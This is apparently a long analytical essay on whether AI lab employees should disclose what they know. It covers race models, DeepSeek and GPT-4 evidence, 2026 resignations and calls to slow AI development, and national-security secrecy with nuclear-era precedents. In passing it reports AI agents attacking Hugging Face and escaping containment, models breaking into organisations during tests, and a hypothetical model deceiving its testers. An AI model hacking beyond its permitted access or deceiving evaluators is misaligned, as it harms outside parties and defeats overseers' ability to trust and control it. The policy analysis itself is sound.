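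In the public-information case, both teams know both capabilities, and the outcome depends on the gap between them. If the stronger team chooses safety level s, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s minus the gap. With e = 1, the weaker team gets nothing from losing, so it will accept any risk that leaves it some chance of success. The stronger team can only prevent this by lowering its safety level to the gap, because the weaker team would then need a level below zero to win. If the gap is 0.2, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five. If the gap is 1 or more, it can choose complete safety. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

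The table applies the same formulas to other values of µ, still with two teams and e = 1.

| Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because it lets teams work out when recklessness would help them win. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. The probability of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ² as µ grows. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, however strong they both are, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues call this result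 an information hazard.

The result has exceptions. With milder enmity (e = 0.5) and µ = 1, the formulas give a 56% risk of disaster when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. The number of teams can also matter more than what they know. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is about 67% whether capabilities are private or public, far above either figure for two teams.

An employee also can't restore the no-information case by staying silent. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that case, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs that release a new model every few months now know a good deal about their own capabilities and something about their rivals'. News of one lab's unreleased model would move its rivals a little further from private towards public information. In Armstrong and colleagues'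 model, that is usually bad when enmity is high, though they add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need for an agreement.

### When a small lead may not decide the race

The higher score always wins in that model, whereas real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states competing for a dangerous military technology, keep the trade-off between safety and performance but make the winner uncertain. If k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' capabilities minus their safety levels, side 1 wins with probability

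exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A side that is ahead by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m = 1, about 65% if m = 6, and 88% if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the side that is ahead wins for certain, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Learning a rival's capability has two opposing effects. The racers may discover that they are far apart, in which case the one behind has little to gain from cutting corners and the one ahead has little to fear. Or they may discover that they are nearly even, and cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, because when a small lead does little to decide the outcome, cutting corners barely raises the chance of winning, even against a close rival. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities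 of up to 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above it.

Three cases illustrate how knowledge of a rival's position can affect a race. Sputnik was public and the United States and the Soviet Union were close, so a race followed. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals didn't know how far behind they were, so they didn't start a race. Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept a treaty that keeps them there in exchange for help with peaceful technology.

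The last case, the missile race of the late 1950s, is the most useful for judging a leak. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

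But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, after it knew the truth. The case is better evidence that exaggeration can start a race than that accurate information can stop one. An insider who overstates what a lab has built could also start a race, and a later correction might not stop it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness, m, is hard to quantify. They suggest that it is low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once developers are improving a technology that already exists. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller and the work was secret. AI could be moving in the same direction. If a lab's models speed up its research, a lead of a few weeks might become permanent, and m would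 be high. If rivals can still catch up within several months, as the lags described earlier suggest, m is lower and there is less reason to fear a disclosure that shows them where they stand.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which carelessness by either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. Everyone then takes less care, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This resembles AI development, where an accident at a lab in fourth place could still hurt the public. A disclosure that panics a trailing lab into taking less care could therefore do harm even if the lab never catches up.

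### What the models leave out

In both models the information is handed out at the start, so nobody chooses whether to reveal it, lies about it or decides whom to tell. The set of competitors is fixed, so news can't attract a new one or bring in more investors. Decisiveness doesn't change during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying races in which the rivals can make agreements as they go.

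Neither model includes the public or a legislature, which is the largest omission for a whistleblower. A warning can lead to a law, a court case or an inspection that changes what every team is allowed to do. It can also lead to a clumsy law, or to a government programme that makes the race worse. These effects could easily be larger than any adjustment the racers make to each other.

The models also concern knowledge of capabilities, whereas a whistleblower may be revealing a danger. They assume that teams already know exactly how much a lower safety level raises the risk of disaster. The closest they come to including a warning is an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which some states consider a disaster worse than other states do. In that extension, races become safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the racers come to see a disaster as worse. A disclosure that makes companies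 take a danger more seriously should work in the same direction.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the best model gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms' behaviour depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how risky it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level.

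In one of their examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's does. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, neither firm has reason to race, whatever its rival does. Convincing evidence that the danger is greater than the firms had believed could therefore make a slowdown possible without government involvement.

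*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players keep racing however large the catastrophe is, because coming second is so bad that waiting loses its value. The disagreement is largely about whether holding back can change what a rival does. A company gains little safety by stopping if a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway and the disaster would affect everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival can notice the slowdown and slow down too. Facts about danger are therefore more likely to slow a race if companies can also see what the others are doing.

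Fudenberg and Koh treat this visibility as a separate problem. Firms keep their newest models internal for a while, and a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. At middling levels of danger, the firms can sustain a slowdown only if this delay is short. An employee who reveals that a lab has a powerful unreleased model might therefore help an agreement hold, even though the same news would make the race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

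More visibility can sometimes make a race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't be sure their rival is rational enough ever to stop. If news of a rival's decision to stop arrives very slowly, both may race forever. Faster news gives a firm a reason to stop first, since its rival will soon notice and follow. But it also means a firm loses little by continuing until its rival has visibly stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop together, while a larger improvement makes stopping worthwhile again.

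*The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology competition between great powers, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Governments or companies would make such an exchange deliberately, but a leader gets nothing back from a leak.

### Evidence from GPT-4 and DeepSeek

There is little evidence on real AI races. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to estimate the effect of a launch. OpenAI was worried that the launch would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten the time before more powerful systems arrived, which it called acceleration risk. It recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes in timing, publicity and commercial strategy would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration,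 as would a quieter communications strategy than the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

Nobody could check these forecasts because OpenAI launched the model without the extra six months. They also concerned a commercial launch, not a warning. OpenAI added that quiet communications had limited effect in its recent launches, particularly when a model had new capabilities that people could easily use. As with o1, access to the model probably mattered more to competitors than the publicity.

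The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 looks like a clearer case of a race speeding up. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on 27 January, a week after the release, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would bring some releases forward.

But some of what followed was already under way. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, before the market panicked. OpenAI had also said in December that it aimed to launch o3-mini around the end of January, and it did. Investors sold shares in the main supplier of AI chips rather than rushing to put money into the race. R1 was also a full release, with downloadable weights and a paper on its training. The episode shows that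 news of a close competitor can alarm a government and make a company promise to hurry, but not how much faster anyone went.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the alarm appeared to have the opposite effect. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR's report appeared in August. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, the report laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, told the newspaper that it was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him.

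Coxon resigned publicly days later, in the second week of September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He rejected the argument that labs must press on because their competitors will, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions".

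Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a call to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh summarise these events in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and report that more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

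Coxon described his reaction to the frank report himself, which gives some support to the link between the two. According to the fuller text of his thread in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he also thought that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more feasible. That is an informed insider's opinion from before Amodei's call, so it isn't evidence that his resignation changed Amodei's or Altman's mind.

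The idea of a coordinated slowdown, and support for it, predated the report. At the World Economic Forum in January, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world. Over the summer, staff at several major developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow down. The report and the resignation may have had more effect on when the leaders spoke than on what they believed.

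Other events in the same weeks might have prompted the calls without METR or Coxon. Days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. In August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the most serious level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. We can't observe what would have happened in September without the resignation, and no comparable industry went through the same summer without a warning.

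Company leaders could also have had commercial reasons for their endorsements. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. Supporting a slower pace is also easier than slowing down, so even if the warnings did produce the endorsements, they may not have slowed the race. Still, the leaders publicly responded to months of alarming news by asking for restraint, which counts against the claim that warnings always make companies hurry.

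Whistleblowers should be careful about applying the examples of METR's report and Coxon's thread to themselves. OpenAI had agreed to METR's investigation, so the report wasn't a leak, and the passages of Coxon's thread that newspapers quoted contained opinions and no technical secrets.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examines how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions.

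The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes those conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports that many readers now expected powerful AI sooner, although he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying much the same thing.

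Rivals could read this as proof that handing research to AI is worthwhile, and regulators could read it as a reason to step in. Mowshowitz wrote his post only four days after the report, too early to know which happened. Anthropic evidently judged that the details would help competitors and that the headline was acceptable to disclose. But the headline is the part most likely to make a competitor hurry, and Anthropic was making this judgement about its own evidence and commercial secrets.

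### Signs an insider can check

An employee can't calculate m or the effective hazard, but can find out a few things that seem important, given the models and the evidence.

Release dates, evaluation results and the lead-time estimates described earlier give a rough idea of how close the rivals are. The effect of a disclosure depends mainly on how it would change a rival's view of the gap. If two labs already believe they are level, one learns little from news that the other has a slightly better unreleased model, but the news could still lead nervous managers to skip tests. The risk of speeding up the race is greatest when a lab that thought it was comfortably ahead learns that it isn't. If competitors are cutting corners because they believe a rumour about a huge breakthrough, the truth may calm them. The effect also depends on whether rivals are able to speed up. Labs that already spend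 all their available chips and money on the race can't go much faster, though they can still become more careless.

A disclosure's effect on a race depends partly on whether the fact concerns speed or danger. News that a lab's new model does in a day what took its researchers a month gives competitors a reason to hurry, while news that the model hid what it was doing from its testers gives competitors building similar systems reason to worry about their own. Many facts concern both. The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's agents were skilled hackers and that the company had failed to contain them, and a government might envy the skill as much as it fears the failure. An insider can at least ask which of the two a rival's management would discuss first.

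One factor is whether the disclosure gives competitors anything to copy, as R1 did and Coxon's thread didn't. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a trailing competitor that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that is also true of companies, a disclosure that helps a laggard catch up is more dangerous than one that only shows how far behind it is. News that a method works, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, is somewhere between the two in danger.

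The signs can conflict. Suppose an employee knows that a model deceived its testers, and that the nearest rival is two months behind and building something similar. The fact is about a danger and gives the rival nothing to copy, which favours speaking. But the rival is close, and a sophisticated deception may also reveal how capable the model is. The employee would have to judge whether the rival's engineers will recognise the problem in their own work, and whether anyone outside the two companies could then make both stop and fix it.

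## The national-security case for silence

A disclosure can do more damage when foreign governments are among its readers. They can use AI for war or repression, and their intelligence services can combine a published fact with stolen ones. People who make this argument think AI lab employees should guard what they know much as engineers guard the design of a new bomber.

### AI as a strategic asset

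The argument's best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will soon be the United States' most important defence secrets. AGI is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

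In 2024 he worried more about algorithmic insights than about model weights. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods used to build it, whereas a method discovered in 2024 could go into every later model. He estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the insights still to come before AGI could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. At the growth rates used earlier, that is a lead of about 10 to 20 months. He added that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, and that American labs were giving away an advantage of the same size through leaks.

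On this view, a lost lead cannot be regained, because nobody can take back a method once a rival has learned it. Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal the weights of a model that could automate AI research, just as such models began to speed up progress. Even a country that had been far behind could then improve its AI about as fast as the leader. He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves room to spend an extra six months on making a superintelligent system safe, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. This argument should also matter to people who care more about safety than about American power, because an employee who discloses secrets to make AI safer could reduce the time available for safety work.

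*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats advanced AI as a national-security matter. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, first through spying and covert tampering and, at worst, through strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It suggests another reason for silence, since an exaggerated leak about a breakthrough could help provoke an attack.

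By 2026, companies were describing their secrets in similar terms. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance", according to Constantin. It has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has a national security advisory council that includes a former deputy director of the CIA, and it warns in its stock-market filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. These are good reasons to think that foreign services want access to the industry, but they are little help in judging whether a safety warning would help a spy.

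Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has progressed quickly since then, and his claim about the American lead is now easier to attack than his forecast. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and warned that they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, or Chinese developers may have found similar methods themselves or trained on American models' outputs. Whatever the reason, American labs do not have a lead of several years that an employee could give away by speaking now.

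### How fragments add up

Intelligence services seldom get a whole secret at once, so they collect pieces. American officials worry that these pieces can reveal a secret when combined, an idea they call the mosaic theory. A federal appeals court accepted a version of it in 1972, when the CIA wanted to censor a book by Victor Marchetti, a former officer. The court reasoned that a fact that seems trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who can see how it fits with other facts.

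Suppose an employee warns that a lab skipped safety tests after a training run finished six weeks early. A foreign intelligence service that already knows how many chips the lab has and when the run began could use that warning to estimate how efficient the lab's training method is. The employee has no way of knowing what information the service already has.

The case of the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room suggests that someone was collecting information of this kind. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors have yet to prove this, and the information he allegedly sought is not a technical secret. AI also makes collecting secrets easier. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have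 deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search it.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, made a related argument about trust in a reply to the "Right to Warn" letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam thought that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous" even when done with good intentions, and that the letter would let safety staff do so whenever they judged it right. He also argued that lab leaders had tolerated, and even supported, years of public talk about AI risk on the understanding that nobody would share confidential information. If leaks ended that understanding, labs could respond by telling their safety staff less. Mowshowitz doubted that confidentiality was the only limit on what OpenAI's employees could say.

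As the mosaic argument holds, an insider's sense that a fact is harmless is weak evidence that it is. But the argument has no natural limit, because almost any fact could complete some larger picture. The labs themselves publish job advertisements, research posts and stock-market filings that a foreign service can read. American courts have also refused to apply the idea without limit. In 1945 an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have gathered the same material.

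To be useful, the argument has to include an estimate of the harm from disclosing a fragment. That harm depends on the chance that an intelligence service lacks the fragment, the chance that it already has the other pieces, and what it could do with the complete picture. Insiders can judge the first and third fairly well but can hardly judge the second. They can still tell that some facts would be more useful to the service than others. Dates, chip counts and efficiency figures are easier to use in a calculation than the fact that a model deceived its testers, which is the part of a warning that people need to hear.

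### What American law protects

In the United States, the argument gets its legal force mainly from the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects national defence information, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects trade secrets. A rule for nuclear weapons information goes further than either act.

| Law | What it protects | What prosecutors must show, in brief | Maximum prison term per count |
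|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Information relating to the national defence | The person wilfully gave it to someone not entitled to it, with reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | Trade secrets | The person stole or passed on the secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
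| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | Trade secrets | The person meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on the design and production of nuclear weapons, whoever produced them | The person disclosed the data, intending to injure the United States or having reason to believe this would happen | Life with intent, otherwise 10 years |

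Section 793 of the Espionage Act doesn't mention classification. The Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that "national defense" covers military matters and the related activities of national preparedness, which is broad enough that prosecutors could try to apply it to AI. But later courts have asked whether the government closely held the information, a test that is hard to apply to a private company's research that no agency has tried to protect. An employee whose lab does secret work for the Pentagon faces a much greater risk of prosecution.

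The Act also applies to people outside government. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. Courts have generally not allowed people charged under the Act to argue that their disclosures benefited the public.

The Economic Espionage Act fits AI lab secrets more naturally, but Congress wrote it to punish theft. Ding's convictions for economic espionage didn't stand, for lack of evidence about what he intended or knew, and an employee who warns a journalist about a dangerous model would be even further from that offence. The ordinary trade-secret offence requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the secret's owner, so it covers an employee who sells a method to a rival much more easily than one who exposes a risk. The law also protects some confidential reports of suspected crimes to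 government officials.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Officials therefore can't classify a private lab's research without a contract, a government-run project or a new law. Aschenbrenner wants something close to classification, with security clearances for researchers, work in sealed facilities and the threat of prison for leaking.

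If an AI lab's work were classified, an employee with a concern about it could lawfully share the details only with cleared officials, inspectors general and some members of Congress. Cleared staff sign lifelong secrecy agreements, and they would risk prosecution for giving classified material to a reporter, however useful the warning. Foreign nationals would mostly lose access, and outside evaluators would need clearances to check anything.

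As far as the public record shows, the US government had not classified any lab's commercial research by the beginning of December 2026. Some government work with the labs is secret. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2025 that it had built models for agencies that handle classified information. But the charges in two prosecutions suggest that the labs' commercial research is not classified. Prosecutors charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act and the OpenAI engineer with intercepting conversations. NDTV also says OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep their research culture open, partly to attract staff, which would hardly be possible if their main work were classified. This evidence is indirect, and a secret order could exist without outsiders knowing.

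Some information about a model could already be secret by law, because the Atomic Energy Act can make data on nuclear weapons design secret from the moment someone produces them, even without government involvement. An employee who finds that a model gives good instructions for building a warhead can report that fact but should not copy the instructions into the report.

### The nuclear precedent

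Advocates of secrecy often appeal to the history of the atomic bomb, when physicists had to decide for themselves whether to publish. The events they cite support different conclusions.

#### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to think in 1933 that neutrons might set off a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that cause further reactions. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, as Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*. Few colleagues were interested, but he took up the idea again after news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939.

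Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered him with "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to warn him that he might later be asked to withhold results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No request came for weeks, and the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. Meanwhile Szilard and Edward Teller had persuaded Fermi to delay Columbia's papers on the same subject.

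Szilard's friends then sent Paris a more careful proposal. Physicists would submit papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but the French refused. According to Weart, they disliked secrecy on principle and thought others would publish first, which might cost them funding for nuclear power. They doubted that private copies could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. As far as they knew, the scheme also came from just two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's history, Smyth attributed the refusal to the publication of one American letter.

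The physicists' self-censorship was not fairly complete until more than a year later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study for the institute, concludes that Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

Joliot's paper is good evidence that one disclosure can matter and that a voluntary pact can fail if one member won't keep it. But the physicists of 1939 earned credit by publishing, so Szilard had to persuade them to give that up. AI labs already profit from keeping their methods secret, so nobody needs to persuade them. An employee's warning would resemble Joliot's paper only if it contained a comparable technical result.

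#### The graphite measurements

In 1940 Fermi's group found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. Fermi thought it was absurd to withhold this result but agreed to. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe reported a wrong measurement, which suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Aschenbrenner argues that the Germans, without Fermi's figure to check against, turned to heavy water, and that this decision doomed their project.

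The unpublished graphite measurement is the best case for silence in the nuclear record, because withholding it may have kept Germany from correcting a mistake. How much this mattered is disputed. Other German scientists soon suspected that impurities explained Bothe's result, and some historians think army officials rejected graphite because purifying it looked too expensive. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the Germans but may not have made much difference, since their programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

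Publishing Fermi's measurement also would not have alerted anyone to a danger. The closest equivalent in AI is an unpublished insight, perhaps the finding that an apparently hopeless training method works. An employee can usually leave such a finding out of a warning. Rivals in 2026 also have many more chances to correct their mistakes, since they can study one another's products.

#### Flyorov and the silent journals

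Secrecy can reveal that there is something to hide. By 1941 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that Americans and Britons had stopped publishing on fission, according to the blog Aussie Observer's *The dog that did not bark* (2009). JF Ptak Science Books, another blog, notes that a major paper on uranium that Flyorov co-wrote in 1940 drew no public response. He concluded that the missing work was secret because it mattered, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies in Britain were already sending reports about the bomb, so it's unclear how much his letter added.

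Fission papers had been common, and their disappearance was what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. This counts against sudden secrecy in AI. If leading labs abruptly stopped publishing a line of safety research, or a government classified a particular method, rivals might learn where to look. Ordinary lab secrecy carries less of this risk. Labs have withheld their main methods for years, so one more unpublished method stands out much less. An individual employee who stays silent gives no signal.

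#### The *Progressive* case

Anyone who reads carefully can learn much of what governments treat as secret. After World War II, a group of young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on the physics of the bomb, including its detonation. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, none of them was an expert, and they worked from prewar papers and the Smyth Report, which the government released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

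In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, barred *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from open literature, factory visits and interviews. The government argued that public facts could become secret when someone assembled them, which is the strongest form of the mosaic argument. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one at home. He considered the risk grave enough to justify blocking publication.

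The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine ran the article in November. The attempt to suppress the information had kept it out of print for about six months and made it famous.

Warren's reasoning resembles the marginal-gain test because he asked how much time a reader would save. It supports silence about designs whose use could be catastrophic. But Morland wanted to prove that secrecy was hiding very little, and he couldn't do that without publishing the design. A lab employee can usually raise a safety concern without publishing technical secrets. A hydrogen bomb design also stays useful for decades, while rivals may reinvent or improve on a training method within a year. The law differs too, since no statute makes AI research secret from the moment it is created.

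### When secrecy protects bad security

If foreign spies are the main danger, the public has a strong interest in learning that a lab's security is weak. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star, says that a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology early in 2023. Executives told employees in April but didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other police. They reasoned that the hacker had stolen no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but law enforcement had no opportunity to check their reasoning.

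Employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In a Reuters report published by NDTV, five unnamed people said staff had taken their worries to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test models, even though employees often modified them. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

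OpenAI answers that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defence. It hired a new security chief in October 2024 and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint". The sequence suggests that outside attention helps, though the Hugging Face attack and the bugging case also gave OpenAI strong reasons to act.

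#### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner was one of the employees who complained. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". By his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says human resources then gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

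OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, telling staff that he had leaked information. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought that was no secret, since OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for its safety work. He says the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him again because it had already warned him over the memo. He also says he turned down nearly $1 million in equity because the exit terms would have restricted what he could say.

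OpenAI disputes the connection. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". According to CryptoSlate, she added that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told its board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident that alarmed him happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so either he and OpenAI mean different incidents or one of them has the order wrong. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment when he first told his story. Outsiders can't settle why OpenAI dismissed him, but both sides agree that he told board members about weak security, and hearing such concerns is part of a board's job.

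His case is a problem for the view that national security requires silence. He is a leading advocate of secrecy at AI labs, yet he has repeatedly told the public that one of them was badly protected. He did so without pointing to an unrepaired flaw, and his own reasoning supports him, since nobody will pay for better security if everyone assumes that the existing security works. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers how the United States could run a national AI programme, concludes that powers other than China have probably penetrated the labs too. If so, silence about poor security keeps the American public from learning something foreign spies already know.

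Publicizing a lab's weak security can help thieves choose a target. If an employee says that one lab has much weaker security than its competitors, criminals who hadn't considered that lab may start there. The information is most useful to them when it is comparative and recent. The employee can give it privately to a regulator who needs it.

### Who decides that silence serves the nation

A company that appeals to national security has a stake in the question it is judging. In 2023 OpenAI's executives decided that a theft of its secrets did not threaten the nation, so they did not report it to the FBI. In 2026 the company called the protection of its secrets a matter of national importance. Technology and espionage both changed in between, so the company may have changed its position in good faith, but each position was convenient when it took it.

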